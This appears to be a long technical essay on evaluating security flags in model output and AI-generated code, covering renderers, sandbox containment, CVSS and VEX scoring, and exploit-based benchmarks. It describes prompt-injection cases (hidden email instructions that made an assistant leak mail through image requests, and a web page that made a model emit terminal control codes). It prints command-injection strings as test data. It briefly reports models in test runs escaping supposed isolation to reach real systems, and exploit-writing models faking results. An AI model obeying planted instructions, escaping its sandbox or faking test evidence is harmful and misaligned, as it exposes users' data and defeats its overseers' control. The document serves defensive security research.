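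Suppose the company behind this client permits images only from its own site, but hasn't yet built that restriction into the client. One user asks how to add JavaScript to a web page, and the reply contains the test string in a code block. The parser treats the string as text, so nothing becomes active and the reply passes. Another user asks for a summary of a document, and the reply includes an image from example.org. The parser finds an image that the client will request from an outside site, so the check flags the reply.

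A search for the word "script" wrongly flags the tutorial and misses the image. It would also flag replies containing "description", "subscription" or "prescription".

Parsing the finished reply isn't always enough, because many clients display text as the model produces it. *The Model Writes the URL That Leaks Your Data*, on the website trackr.live, describes a Copilot flaw that Varonis Threat Labs disclosed in June 2026. The product was supposed to wrap the model's output in a code block, but the browser rendered an image from the unfinished reply before that happened. If this secondhand account is right, a check of the final text would have found a harmless code block. The check has to parse each partial reply that the client displays.

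Looking at the screen isn't a reliable way to do the third step either. In a demonstration by the security firm Checkmarx, the client sent the request even though no picture appeared in the chat.

The fourth step depends on what the approved sites do with the requests they receive. Superhuman, an email product, allowed Markdown images from docs.google.com. Simon Willison reported in January 2026 that Google Forms runs on that domain and saves data that arrives in an image request. Hidden instructions in an email could therefore make the product's assistant submit the contents of other emails to an attacker's form. A check that compared image addresses with the approved list would have passed the assistant's reply. Superhuman has since fixed the problem.

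### Pattern rules for displayed text

garak, an open-source scanner for language models, tests for several of these problems. A "probe" sends the model prompts that try to produce a certain kind of output, and a "detector" scores the reply. The XSS detector looks for known test scripts, and the basic detectors for Markdown images are regular expressions, so these are pattern rules.

The XSS detector in garak looks for particular strings, not just the word "script", so an ordinary JavaScript tutorial would usually pass. But the rules match text without checking what a client would do with it. The basic image detector would match `![logo](https://example.org/logo.png?width=200)`, where the part after the question mark only sets the picture's width. It would miss an image that carries data elsewhere in the address, which Microsoft lists as another possibility. A second detector checks whether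 the address contains information from the conversation, which should remove false alarms like the width example.

The probes were clearly designed with rendering in mind. Some prompts tell the model not to use a code block, presumably because an image in a code block wouldn't load. The garak documentation also separates images, which can leak data without a click, from links, which someone has to click. But if a model ignores the instruction and puts the image in a code block, the basic detector still counts a hit.

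Other databases and tools reuse these results. AVID (2026), a public database of AI flaws, has an entry for Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2-Instruct-0905. The model passed five of seven tests with garak's XSS detector, for a score of 71.4. The probe tries to get the model to write a Markdown link that contains JavaScript. The script can run only if a client converts the link to working HTML and someone clicks it. In a client that removes `javascript:` links, none of the seven replies could cause harm through this attack. The score reflects only how often the model wrote the string, and seven tests are too few to measure that well.

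DefectDojo, which companies use to track vulnerabilities, can import garak's hits. It labels cross-site scripting (XSS) hits CWE-79, according to DefectDojo's *Garak (LLM vulnerability scanner)*. Many garak detectors give every match the maximum score of 1.0, so most real hits fall in the upper severity levels. A company can therefore have a severe XSS finding on record even though no browser has run a script.

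It is hard to know how common such false alarms are. garak's *Detector Quality Metrics* explains how the project measures its detectors' precision and recall on replies that people and language models have labeled as showing or not showing the behavior each detector looks for. garak doesn't break the figures down by renderer, and OWASP, Google and Microsoft don't give false positive rates by renderer in their guidance either. Someone could measure this by loading the same replies in several chat clients and recording which scripts run and which requests go out.

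### Control codes in a terminal

Terminals ignore HTML but respond to control codes, most of which begin with an invisible "escape" character. Programs use these codes to color text or move the cursor. The codes have no such effect in a browser.

Embrace The Red's *Terminal DiLLMa* presents a small command-line program that sends a file or web page to GPT-4o and prints the answer. A web page with hidden instructions made the model produce codes that changed the text color, moved the cursor, cleared the screen and beeped. Other codes could hide parts of the answer or write to the user's clipboard. Newer models may be better at ignoring hidden instructions, but a terminal will execute the codes whichever model writes them.

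Whether output is safe to display depends on the specific terminal. Apple's terminal doesn't support clickable links, while the one in the code editor VS Code supports them and asks for confirmation before opening one. But Apple's terminal responds to a control code that makes it look up an internet address, which can leak a little data without a click. Control codes can also put text on the clipboard. Most of the terminals that Embrace The Red tried removed the final line break from that text, so pasting it wouldn't immediately run a command, but some kept it.

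The remedy is to print control codes as visible characters, as the Unix command `cat -v` does. A model can also write a code in visible form itself, for example in a lesson about terminals. garak has separate probes for raw and escaped codes. This distinction is sensible because a terminal responds to raw codes but not to escaped ones, unless another program decodes them first.

### When nobody knows the renderer

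Output often ends up somewhere its author didn't expect. A user may copy a reply from a safe chat window into a live web page. A web service may log replies that an administrator later opens in a terminal. Samuel and colleagues acknowledge that even their automatic escaping guarantees nothing if other code uses the result in an unintended context. They suggest separate tools to check that code.

One approach is to flag any output that could be active in at least one renderer. The table compares the results of this rule on four replies with a verdict for each renderer. As before, the chat client blocks raw HTML but loads outside images.

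| Reply | Chat client | Web page, inserted unescaped | Terminal | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JavaScript tutorial with the test string in a Markdown code block | inert | runs the script | inert | flag |
| Summary with a Markdown image from example.org | sends a request | inert | inert | flag |
| Text with a raw code that clears the screen | inert | inert | clears the screen | flag |
| "The server is running." | inert | inert | inert | no flag |

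Each of the first three replies is active in only one place, but all three get the same worst-case verdict. A developer who maintains the chat client needs to know about the second reply and would waste time on the other two. If the list of possible renderers included a shell, almost any text could be suspicious. For example, `reboot` is harmless in a chat window, but it restarts the server if an application passes it to a shell with root privileges.

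Worst-case verdicts make more sense when the output has no fixed destination, as with a public dataset of model replies that anyone might load into any program. They also help when a team's list of places where the output is displayed is incomplete. A team that lists only the chat window may forget that the product emails a copy of each conversation, and email programs can load images too.

For most products, one verdict for each declared renderer seems better, as long as the list covers everywhere the product itself sends the text, including emails, exported files and logs. Text that users copy elsewhere needs different treatment. Someone who asked for a script and pastes it into their own page presumably wants it to run, so a flag on the tutorial would be a false alarm there too. The risk is greater if the reply contains something active that the user didn't ask for and may not notice.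 A verdict could cover this case with a condition, such as "inert in this chat client, but contacts example.org wherever Markdown images load".

A benchmark that gives each model a single score has to specify a renderer. Otherwise, it may penalize models for writing HTML, much as pattern rules penalize them for documented system calls.

Products have an advantage over benchmarks because they can store a reply's original text and wait until display to escape it, when the application knows the renderer and the text's position in the output. Escaping before storage can garble harmless text and leave dangerous text active. If an application escapes a reply for the web and later shows it in a terminal, every `<` appears as `&lt;`, and any control codes still work because standard HTML escaping doesn't change them.

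## Containment: how a sandbox changes the verdict

Containment, or sandboxing, restricts the files, network connections and privileges available to a program on a server, much as a chat client that blocks raw HTML limits what a reply can do on the screen. An attacker who takes over the program faces the same restrictions, so containment can make a flaw much less useful to them without any change to the code.

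### What each limit blocks

| Containment | What it blocks | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Container, which gives a program its own view of files, processes and network | Reading the host machine's files and interfering with its other programs | Everything inside the container, any host folders shared with it, and flaws in the kernel (the core of the operating system), which it shares with the host |
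| Restricted user | Changing system files and reading other users' private files | Everything that account can read, often including the application's own data and passwords |
| Read-only file system | Replacing programs or leaving a backdoor on the disk | Reading files, running commands, and changing data in a database elsewhere |
| Network limits | Incoming limits stop outsiders from connecting, and outgoing limits stop a hijacked program from contacting other machines | Local damage, and anything that fits through the permitted connections |
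| Sandboxed browser frame | Access to the surrounding page, and scripts unless the page permits them | Images that load from outside sites, and scripts inside the frame if the page permits them |

The example attack on call B, which prints `/etc/passwd`, would succeed under a restricted user because every account on an ordinary Linux system can read that file. It would also succeed on a read-only file system. In a container, the attack would print the container's `/etc/passwd`, which lists the container's accounts and not the host's.

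A sandboxed frame would stop the test script from the previous section, but an image address could still carry data to an outside site. A script in the frame can also remove the sandbox if the framed content comes from the page's own site and the page permits both scripts and same-site access.

### The chance of an attack and the damage it does

A rough way to express the risk from a flaw is

expected harm = chance that someone exploits it × damage if they do

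Containment mostly lowers the damage an exploit can do. A container by itself does little to lower the chance that an exploit succeeds. The BaxBench benchmark runs every web application in a container and attacks it, and the exploits still succeeded against 68 of the 166 working applications that DeepSeek-V4.1-flash wrote for Lunghi and colleagues.

Limits on incoming connections are the main exception, because an attacker who can't connect to a server can't send it anything. Limits on outgoing connections apply after the attacker has got in.

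Whether a flaw is exploitable is a separate question from how much harm it could cause. If a check tests only for exploitability, running the code in a container usually shouldn't change the result.

### Call B in two containers

Suppose a test program starts a new container with no network access, runs the status page's ping function inside it with a host name the tester chose, and then deletes the container. The host name `example.org; cat /etc/passwd` still makes the shell run a second command, but the file it prints came with the container's software and may be the same in thousands of copies. A command that deletes every file would destroy only a container that the test program was going to delete anyway. The attacker could still use up the host machine's memory or processor time if nobody has set limits, or escape through a kernel flaw.

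A real status page can't run this way because visitors have to connect to it and `ping` has to send packets out. The company could permit only incoming web requests and outgoing pings, but an attacker could still use pings to send out a stolen file in small pieces. The Linux version of `ping` has an option that fills each packet with up to 16 bytes of the caller's choice.

Suppose the container also holds the password for the company's customer database, stored in an environment variable. Applications often receive passwords this way. A visitor enters `example.org; env`, and the shell prints the environment variables. If the page displays the output of `ping`, the password appears in the visitor's browser. A ban on outgoing connections doesn't help because the server sends the password in its reply to the visitor's request.

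If the container can connect to the database, the visitor may not need to copy the password, because injected commands can read or delete customer records from inside the container. The container still protects the host's files, but the customer records were probably worth more. The code and the container software are the same in both cases, so a scan of the code would find no difference.

### The server that has to listen on 0.0.0.0

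With call B, containment makes a flaw less harmful. It can also make a suspicious line necessary, as in BaxBench.

A server program has to tell the operating system which of the machine's network addresses it will accept connections on. Programmers call this binding. In Flask, it can look like this:

```python
app.run(host="0.0.0.0", port=5000)
```

A server bound to 127.0.0.1, the loopback address, accepts connections only from programs on the same machine. One bound to 0.0.0.0 accepts them on all of the machine's IPv4 addresses, so other computers can connect unless something else blocks them. Binding to loopback is a sensible default for a tool that only its owner should use.

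A container normally has its own loopback address, so if a server inside it binds to 127.0.0.1, only programs in that container can connect, and even the host machine can't. BaxBench's tests and exploits come from outside the container, so it requires servers to bind to 0.0.0.0. Semgrep's rule `avoid_app_run_with_bad_host` flags this binding with severity WARNING. Lunghi and colleagues call the finding "a false positive in context". Models that received it usually removed the binding, which left the application unreachable.

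The flag is false here because whoever starts the container, not this line, determines who can reach the server. With the same Python code, the Docker option `-p 127.0.0.1:5000:5000` makes the server available only on the host machine, while `-p 5000:5000` by default makes it available on all the host's addresses.

The rule also doesn't reliably detect this exposure. All 166 of DeepSeek's working applications must accept connections from outside their containers, or they would have failed the tests. Semgrep and Bandit together flagged only 57 of them for any reason, so the other 109 have the same exposure but no flag. This is probably because the rule matches `app.run`, as its name suggests, and applications built with other web frameworks start their servers differently.

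The same line can be a real problem elsewhere. A developer who runs it on a laptop in a café may let everyone on the wireless network connect to the application. If Flask's debug mode is also on, they may be able to reach its console. A cloud server with a public address and no firewall would expose the application to the whole internet, which is fine for a public website but not for an administration page without a password. If a container shares the host's network instead of having its own addresses, 0.0.0.0 again means all of the host's addresses.

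A programmer could have the code read the address from a setting, with 127.0.0.1 as the default, and change it to 0.0.0.0 only in the container. This is a better design for code that people will run in several places. It would probably also stop the rule from flagging the code, although the server in the container would be as exposed as before.

### Scoring one flaw twice

Security teams can already use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates vulnerabilities from 0 to 10, to record how a deployment changes a flaw's severity. FIRST, a US non-profit that supports security incident response teams, published the official specification of version 4.0 as *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023).

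The base metrics describe the flaw under a reasonable worst case. Some cover how hard the flaw is to exploit, and others cover its impact on the vulnerable system and on any "subsequent" systems the attacker can harm through it. The software's maker usually sets them. The organization that runs the software can then add environmental metrics, including a modified version of each base metric that replaces the original value in the calculation.

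Suppose call B runs with root privileges behind a public web form. An attacker can exploit it over the network, without an account, special conditions or another person's help, and gain full control of the machine. The base metrics for impact on its confidentiality, integrity and availability are therefore all "high". If the damage is limited to that machine, the metrics for subsequent systems are all "none", and the score is 9.3. CVSS SIG's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* uses the same metrics for a flaw that gives an attacker complete control of a network device.

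FIRST gives an example of containment that fits call B well. A service runs with administrator privileges by default, but one organization runs it with reduced privileges, so its analyst may lower all three impacts on the vulnerable system from high to low. Under the version 4.0 scoring rules, this change reduces the score from 9.3 (critical) to 6.9 (medium).

| Where call B runs | Metrics that differ from the first row | Score |
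|---|---|---|
| Root privileges, open to the internet | none | 9.3 |
| Behind a firewall | attack vector: adjacent network | 8.7 |
| Server listens only on the loopback address | attack vector: local | 8.6 |
| Restricted user with little to read or change | impact on the vulnerable system: low | 6.9 |
| Credentials give the attacker control of other systems | impact on subsequent systems: high | 10.0 |

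The scores for the firewall and the loopback address come from the CVSS SIG's example. The 10.0 comes from *Worked Examples*, a guide that scores a flaw in the Erlang programming platform with the same metrics as the last row. Moving a vulnerable server from all addresses to loopback, which Semgrep's rule encourages, lowers the score by only 0.7 points, although it may exclude nearly every attacker. The credentials add 0.7 points, but the score is capped at 10.

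The 6.9 score also depends on what the analyst counts as the vulnerable system. FIRST lists a "containerized service" as an example of a system. An attacker who controls everything inside a container has full control of that system, so an analyst could leave all three impacts at high and the score at 9.3. Another analyst could treat the whole server as the vulnerable system and rate the impacts low. A third might decide that a throwaway container holds nothing of value and rate every impact "none", for a score of 0. CVSS SIG states that the standard does not list which mitigations justify which changes, and leaves this choice to the organization.

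A reader of its own guide could easily overestimate a single control. The guide's examples add one mitigation after another to the same flaw, but the tables compare each new score with the original 9.3. The row for a read-only file system therefore shows a drop from 9.3 to 4.4. That row also counts a firewall, intrusion prevention, administrator-only access, document sandboxing and encryption, which had already lowered the score to 4.6, so the read-only file system accounts for only 0.2 points.

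According to the guide, an analyst may also lower the integrity impact to low or none for a read-only container, because an attacker can't change the data within it. That seems too generous for many web applications, which keep their important data in a database they must be able to change.

### When a product is "not affected"

A Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX) statement records whether a known vulnerability affects a particular product. A software supplier might publish one after its customers' scanners find a vulnerable library in the product. The status is "affected", "not affected", "fixed" or "under investigation". *Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX)* (2022), from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, defines five justifications for "not affected". Two apply when the product doesn't contain the vulnerable component or the vulnerable code, and the other three apply when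 the code is present.

VEX is for known vulnerabilities in products, not for flags on newly generated code, but the same categories can sort the facts about call B:

| Fact about call B | Justification it would support |
|---|---|
| Nothing in the application can ever call the function | Vulnerable code not in execute path |
| The programmer wrote the host name into the file | Vulnerable code cannot be controlled by adversary |
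| The application always passes the host name through `shlex.quote` first | Inline mitigations already exist |
| A container limits what injected commands can reach | None, so the product is affected |

CISA uses Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, as an example of unreachable code. Applications that used OpenSSL only to generate random numbers never called the vulnerable code. CISA also warns against assuming that a program will always follow the same path, because an attacker may be able to divert it.

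The container in the last row doesn't count as an inline mitigation, although CISA lists sandboxing through memory separation as an example of one. A mitigation has to prevent exploitation completely, at least for known attacks, and this container lets the attacker run commands. The protection must also be built into the product, and the user must not be able to configure it or turn it off. CISA's example is a device's built-in firewall that blocks the vulnerable port and that the user can't change. A container's network limits usually don't meet this requirement because whoever starts the container chooses them.

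VEX has no "not affected" justification for partial protection, but CVSS can record it as a lower score. A supplier that ships call B in a container should therefore mark the product "affected", and each customer can lower the score for its own deployment.

Organizations use the label for mitigations in different ways. ProteanOS, a small software project, applies it to sandboxing and network isolation in general, and its short definition omits CISA's conditions. Docker's *Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX)* page reserves it for vulnerabilities that Docker has patched in its own images. Someone who reads only the label can't tell whether a supplier fixed the code or isolated it.

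When DefectDojo imports one of these statements, it marks a finding with an inline mitigation as "mitigated" and a finding in unreachable code as a "false positive". The distinction is useful because a mitigated flaw becomes exploitable again if the mitigation is removed. Unreachable code can also become reachable, but usually only after someone changes the program. DevGuard has users work through the justifications in order, with mitigations last, on the grounds that the earlier ones are stronger and easier to verify. If none fits, it directs them to fix the flaw or accept the risk.

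### Does containment excuse bad code?

Many security reviewers would object to lowering a flaw's severity because of a sandbox. The argument from reuse applies here too, because code often ends up running outside its original sandbox. If someone moves call B from a test container to a public server, the call may keep its low score.

Call B becomes far more dangerous if a developer adds a database password to its container, even though the code hasn't moved or changed. A scanner that runs only when the code changes would not recheck the call.

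A sandbox can also be less isolated than its operators believe. In 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models in supposedly isolated test runs had reached real systems. A company with less security expertise is unlikely to do better with an untested container.

VEX and CVSS don't fully settle how a sandbox should change the verdict. CISA's VEX document excludes attacks that chain a known flaw with a future or unknown one, which is one way to escape a sandbox. The CVSS SIG recommends validating controls before changing any scores, but it also suggests taking facts about the environment from a company's equipment database, and admits that such databases are typically far from complete and accurate. It argues that "some data is always better than none", but a database that lists a nonexistent firewall is worse than no data, because it would lower the scores of flaws that anyone can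 reach.

The objection is a good reason to keep the flaw on record, and it is decisive for a check of insecure practices, since call B is the same bad practice in any container. It is a weaker reason to ignore containment when deciding what to fix first. A company that gives call B the same priority in a throwaway container and on a public server may spend a day fixing the container while the server stays vulnerable. The CVSS SIG reports "significant efficiency gains" from environmental scoring but gives no measurements.

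### Two scores and a test

Reporting a flaw separately from its severity inside the sandbox makes the report slightly longer, but it preserves both the warning and the priorities. Deleting flags on sandboxed code gives the shortest list of problems, but anyone who later moves the code out of the sandbox gets no warning. Ignoring the sandbox keeps the warning, but readers can't tell which flaws are most urgent.

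CVSS notation can already record the effect of containment. FIRST calls a score from base metrics alone CVSS-B and one that also includes environmental metrics CVSS-BE. It requires anyone who publishes a score to publish the metrics too, which CVSS writes as a string of abbreviations. For call B under a restricted user, the string ends in `MVC:L/MVI:L/MVA:L`, which sets the modified confidentiality, integrity and availability impacts to low. These three entries lower the score to account for containment. If the code moves to an unprotected server, deleting them restores the score to 9.3.

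The discount should apply only to isolation that someone has verified in the actual deployment. A tester can open a shell inside the container, under the account the application uses, and try to contact an outside machine, write to the disk and read a file that exists only on the host. The tester should also search the environment variables and files for passwords. A connection can fail for other reasons, such as a mistyped address, so the tester should try the same connection from a container without the network restriction. If it succeeds there, the original failure is much better evidence that the restriction works. These tests can't rule out an unknown kernel flaw, so even a verified container doesn't justify a score of 0.

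The report should state what the tester checked and when. If the sandbox led to a more lenient verdict, that leniency should end whenever the container's settings, credentials or shared folders change. A program that automatically creates short-lived containers could run the tests on each one.

In BaxBench, the specification requires the 0.0.0.0 line and the server doesn't work without it, so the line isn't a flaw, even one of reduced severity. A reviewer could drop the warning and check the container's port settings instead, since those determine who can connect.

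A benchmark that gives models short tasks without specifying a deployment has no container to test. It should report the full severity of a vulnerability, even if its own test program runs the code in a sandbox.

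## Confirming a flag by running the code

A test program that runs generated code in a sandbox can also attack it there. An exploit test starts the generated code, checks that it works, sends an attack, and looks for an effect the tester defined in advance. If the effect appears, that result is much harder to dispute than a flag from a pattern rule.

For the status page with call B behind its web form, the steps could be:

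1. Start the page in a new container and wait until it answers requests.
2. Submit `127.0.0.1` and check that the page reports a reply.
3. Submit `127.0.0.1; cat /canary`, where `/canary` is a file that the tester has just filled with a random string.
4. Look for the random string in the page.

Call B as written fails the second step because `ping` never stops on Linux, so the page doesn't load. Suppose the programmer fixes this with `"ping -c 1 " + host`, which sends a single packet.

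The random string has to be in the file, not in the attack. If the tester submitted `127.0.0.1; echo 8f3a` and looked for `8f3a`, a safe page that repeats its input in an error message would seem vulnerable. The tester should also send the same attack to the repaired version, `run(["ping", "-c", "1", host])`. If the string appears there too, the test is broken.

### Two benchmarks that attack the code

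*BaxBench* (2025) has 392 tasks, combining 28 scenarios with 14 web frameworks. In each task, a model writes the server side of a web application. The benchmark runs functional tests on the program, then attacks it with exploits written by security experts. In the results from early 2025, the best model, OpenAI's o1, wrote correct code for 62% of the tasks. On average, the exploits succeeded against about half of each model's correct programs. The more recent DeepSeek-V4.1-flash did somewhat better in Lunghi and colleagues' tests, at 41%.

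*CWEval* (Peng, Cui and colleagues, 2025) contains 119 smaller tasks that cover 31 CWE classes in five programming languages. Each task has functional tests, security tests and at least two reference solutions. The secure solution must pass every test, and the insecure one must pass the functional tests but fail a security test. Like the repaired `ping` call above, this pair shows that the tests can distinguish secure code from insecure code. The security tests also check for effects other than a wrong return value, such as a function that runs too long, an invalid memory access or an injected database command.

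CWEval's main score, func-sec@k, estimates the chance that at least one of k programs from a model is both correct and secure. If c of the n programs sampled for a task pass all the tests, the estimate for that task is

func-sec@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k programs from n. For k = 1, this is simply c/n. Larger values of k are less useful for security, because someone who gets ten programs from a model usually doesn't know which of them is the secure one.

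In the original tests, GPT-4o wrote a correct program 81% of the time and a correct, secure one 50% of the time. *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (Le, Jang and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 2026 models. On their first attempts, GPT-5.4-mini wrote correct, secure code 61% of the time and the smaller GPT-5.4-nano did so 53% of the time.

If code is tested only for security, useless code can score well. Peng and colleagues tested CodeLlama-7B before and after fine-tuning with SafeCoder, a method meant to make generated code more secure. The share of programs that were correct fell from 31% to 15%, and the share that were both correct and secure fell from 14% to 7%. Among the correct programs, the share that were secure rose only from 45% to 48%.

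### A secure example that isn't secure

Peng and colleagues illustrate the weaknesses of static analysis with a function that should redirect visitors only to example.com and its subdomains. CodeQL has a rule for unsafe ways of checking the address, but it misses an insecure version that first stores "example.com" in a variable. They also present a version that they consider secure and CodeQL flags. With shorter variable names, it looks like this:

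```python
site = urlparse(target).netloc
ending = ".".join(site.split(".")[-2:])
if ending.endswith("example.com"):
    return redirect(target)
```

The code takes the last two parts of the host name and checks whether they end in "example.com". For `http://attack-example.com`, those parts are `attack-example.com`, which ends in "example.com", so the function sends the visitor to the attacker's site. CodeQL's flag was correct. Peng and colleagues use the same address to break another version in the same illustration. Running the supposedly secure version with that address would have revealed the mistake.

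### What each outcome proves

| Outcome | What it shows about security |
|---|---|
| The program doesn't start | Nothing |
| It starts but fails the functional tests | Very little, since a program that does nothing is hard to exploit |
| It works and the attack succeeds | Someone with the tester's access can exploit it |
| It works and the attack fails | This attack failed under these conditions |

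A successful exploit nearly rules out a false positive if it exploits the flagged flaw. In *BaxBench*, an analyzer may flag an application only for the required 0.0.0.0 binding, while the exploit succeeds through an unrelated database query. A count by program records a true positive because the program is insecure, even though the flag was wrong.

The exploit also has to work with the privileges a realistic attacker would have. In *SEC-bench Pro*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked models to trigger known vulnerabilities in browser engines and the Linux kernel. Some of the kernel flaws are dangerous because an ordinary user can exploit them. GPT-5.5 succeeded on 73 of these flaws in an early version of the test that ran every exploit as root. When the researchers reran the same exploits as an ordinary user, 49 failed.

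A failed exploit proves much less than a successful one. Suppose the status page deletes semicolons from the host name. The attack above would fail, but `127.0.0.1 && cat /canary` would work. If the page displays only "up" or "down", the injected command runs but the random string never appears. The tester would then need a command with another detectable effect, such as creating a file in the container.

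Even good security tests don't cover every attack. CWEval's secure reference solution for the redirect task accepts an address if its host name is the permitted domain or ends in a dot followed by that domain. The solution appears to accept `https://attack.com\.example.com`, because Python's address parser treats everything after the two slashes as the host name, but browsers treat the backslash as a slash and go to attack.com. A program that sends the address to the browser unchanged would therefore be exploitable, even though the solution passes all of CWEval's tests.

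For this reason, the share of programs that survive the exploits in *BaxBench* is an upper bound on the share that are secure, so adding better exploits can lower a model's score or leave it unchanged.

### Exploits in programs with clean scans

Experts can't write exploits by hand for every generated program, so researchers have begun to use language models for this. Pourleyli, Urmi and Melo (2026), in *Beyond Static Guarantees*, looked for exploitable flaws in programs that static analyzers had passed. In September 2026, they reported results for 1,355 Python samples from three datasets of security-related code:

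1. Bandit and Semgrep scanned all the samples. They flagged 701 and reported nothing for the other 654.
2. An agent based on GPT-5.4-nano read each of the 654 clean samples five times. It kept a suspected weakness if at least three of the five runs reported it, which left 394 suspected weaknesses in 235 samples.
3. A second agent based on the same model wrote exploits for each suspected weakness and ran them in a container without network access. It also made five attempts, and a weakness counted as confirmed if at least three succeeded.

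| Result of the exploit stage | Suspected weaknesses |
|---|---|
| Confirmed | 120 |
| Partly confirmed | 20 |
| Not triggered | 208 |
| Inconclusive | 46 |

The confirmed weaknesses were in 83 samples, or 12.7% of those with clean scans. Counting partly confirmed weaknesses, the total is 95 samples, or 14.5%. Pourleyli and colleagues stress that "not triggered" doesn't mean a weakness is absent. The container had no network access or outside services, which some attacks need.

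The results show that a clean scan doesn't prove that code is secure, but the 12.7% figure is hard to apply to ordinary code. Of the 120 confirmed weaknesses, 106 come from RedCode, a dataset of deliberately risky scenarios. The agent confirmed just two of 37 suspected weaknesses in SecurityEval, the only manually curated set of programming tasks among the three datasets.

Some of the confirmations also seem weak. The second agent confirmed all 29 suspected weaknesses in two classes involving poor random numbers. Pourleyli and colleagues acknowledge that this often meant showing only that a random number generator isn't suitable for cryptography. That is true of Python's ordinary generator in any program, even one that only shuffles a playlist. An attack on a particular program would have to predict something that matters, such as a password reset code. An exploit test that doesn't show this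 flags the generator regardless of how the program uses it, as a keyword rule would.

Both agents use the same model, so the second may repeat the first one's mistakes, and no human analyst reviewed the verdicts. Pourleyli and colleagues call their rates a lower bound on exploitability in these datasets, but this is true only if the confirmations are correct.

The study doesn't measure how many flags were false alarms, because the pipeline discarded the 701 flagged samples without attacking them. The pipeline also applied no severity threshold, so the 701 would include any program flagged only for call A. Running the same exploits on the flagged samples would be a useful next step.

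The whole pipeline took about 29 hours and 96 million tokens (the word fragments that language models process). Bandit and Semgrep ran for only 77 seconds of that time. The exploit stage took about 166 seconds and 182,000 tokens per suspected weakness, including all five attempts.

### Counterexamples from a running program

A model that writes exploits can also produce fake ones. It might write a script that replaces the function under test with a vulnerable copy, or one that reads a secret file itself and then reports a leak. FALCON, a system Le and colleagues presented in October 2026, includes checks against both.

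In FALCON, an attacker model writes scripts that call the new code with hostile inputs but don't specify what a correct result would be. The system rejects any script that redefines its target or performs the dangerous operation itself. It runs the rest in a sandbox and records a trace, including inputs, return values, errors, side effects and the chain of function calls. It uses this chain to check that the target code caused the suspicious behavior. In tests on whole repositories, these checks rejected 11.4% of the scripts.

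The system first searches the remaining traces for crashes from memory errors, then applies 21 fixed detectors for the effects of known weaknesses, such as an injected command that ran. A language model judges only the traces that are still undecided. The system labels a program insecure if any of its traces is insecure. If the checks reject every script, the verdict is "no-evidence" instead of "secure", so a broken test doesn't count as a pass.

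A verdict of "insecure" comes with a counterexample, which consists of the script, its trace and the reason for the verdict. A coding model can use the counterexample to repair its program. Le and colleagues compared this feedback with three alternatives on CWEval. GPT-5.4-mini had five rounds to write and repair its solutions and had no access to the benchmark's own tests.

| Source of feedback | Change in share that the source rated secure | Change in share correct and secure by CWEval's tests |
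|---|---|---|
| FALCON | +33.3 points | +25.2 points |
| CodeQL | +5.0 points | +6.7 points |
| Language model that reads the code | +16.0 points | none |
| Model-written tests with expected results | +11.8 points | −1.7 points |

With FALCON, the number of correct and secure programs rose from 73 to 103 out of 119. The drop in the last row is only two programs, so it could be chance. The last two methods still rated the code as more secure, although the hidden tests showed no improvement.

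Running code doesn't guarantee good feedback. The last row also comes from executed tests, but the attacker model had to supply the expected result for each one. A wrong expected result can make a correct program look insecure, and the coding model may then break it. FALCON checks only whether a recorded run shows a violation.

Le and colleagues also measured how accurately each method recognizes insecure behavior:

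| Method | False positive rate | Insecure cases missed |
|---|---|---|
| FALCON's fixed stages | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| All three stages, with GPT-5-mini | 2.7% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.2, reading every trace | 23.9% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.2, reading the code | 50.4% | 28.1% |
| CodeQL | 18.0% | 66.4% |

This comparison favors FALCON and the model that reads traces, because their traces came from running the inputs in CWEval's own tests. FALCON only had to recognize a successful attack rather than find one. CodeQL and the model that read the code didn't have these traces.

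Finding the attack seems to be the harder part in larger programs. On SusVibes, a set of 186 tasks in full repositories, FALCON raised the share of GPT-5.4's solutions that met the benchmark's security standard from 20.3% to 25.3%, but about three quarters still failed to meet it.

### Did the exploit hit the right flaw?

Even with a trace, someone has to decide whether an attack worked. Lee and colleagues studied this problem on 344 known vulnerabilities, 137 of them in the Linux kernel. They gave each model the vulnerable source code, the type of flaw and the expected type of error, and asked it to write a program that triggers the flaw. The strongest setup, OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5.5, solved 58% of the tasks.

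A simple grader counts any crash as a success, even one from an unrelated bug. A stricter, widely used rule requires a crash in the vulnerable version and a clean exit in the officially patched version. Lee and colleagues also ran each exploit on the latest version of the software and gave the evidence from all three runs to a language-model judge, which had to decide whether the crash came from the target flaw. The table shows the results for GPT-5.5's Linux run, where manual review found 106 true solves.

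| Grader | Solves credited | False positives | True solves missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any crash | 116 | 10 | 0 |
| Crash before the patch, clean exit after | 52 | 2 | 56 |
| Language-model judge | 102 | 3 | 7 |

The strict rule had a precision of 96% but missed more than half of the true solves. The judge had a precision of 97% and a recall of 93%.

The strict rule rejected an exploit for CVE-2023-31248, a flaw in which the kernel uses memory that it has already freed. The exploit caused the expected error in the right source file, and the latest kernel blocked it cleanly, but the patched version still crashed because of a closely related bug. In other cases, the patched program stopped the attack but ended with an error code, or the test machine failed partway through.

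Lee and colleagues tried a looser rule that accepted a crash if either the patched or the latest version exited cleanly. Across all the models they tested, this rule produced 61 false positives, compared with four for the judge.

The manual review covered every exploit the judge had marked as verified and every rejected one that had crashed the vulnerable version. If the reviewers could see the judge's verdicts, they may have been more likely to agree with them. The large gap between the judge and the strict rule probably doesn't depend on this, because the missed exploits produced specific error reports that pointed to the right code.

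The judge also received error messages giving the type and location of each failure, which a judge that only reads code would not have. It made no mistakes on the browser engines, whose reports give an exact file and line. Its remaining errors were all on Linux, where the evidence was less clear.

For a flag on generated code, the repaired program can replace the patched version. If the attack works on the original program and fails on the repaired one, the flagged line was probably responsible. But here too, a rule that requires a perfectly clean exit could reject a valid exploit, for example if the repaired status page returns an error for the strange host name.

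### Should the search start from a static-analysis report?

OpenAI decided against running exploit tests only on code flagged by pattern rules in Codex Security, its product for finding vulnerabilities in repositories. Testing only flagged code would save resources, because exploit tests need far more than pattern rules do. OpenAI explains the decision in *Why Codex Security Doesn’t Include a SAST Report* (2026) (SAST is the industry's term for static security analysis). The post argues for the decision but gives no measurements, and OpenAI sells the product, so the post is not evidence of better results.

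OpenAI gives three reasons:

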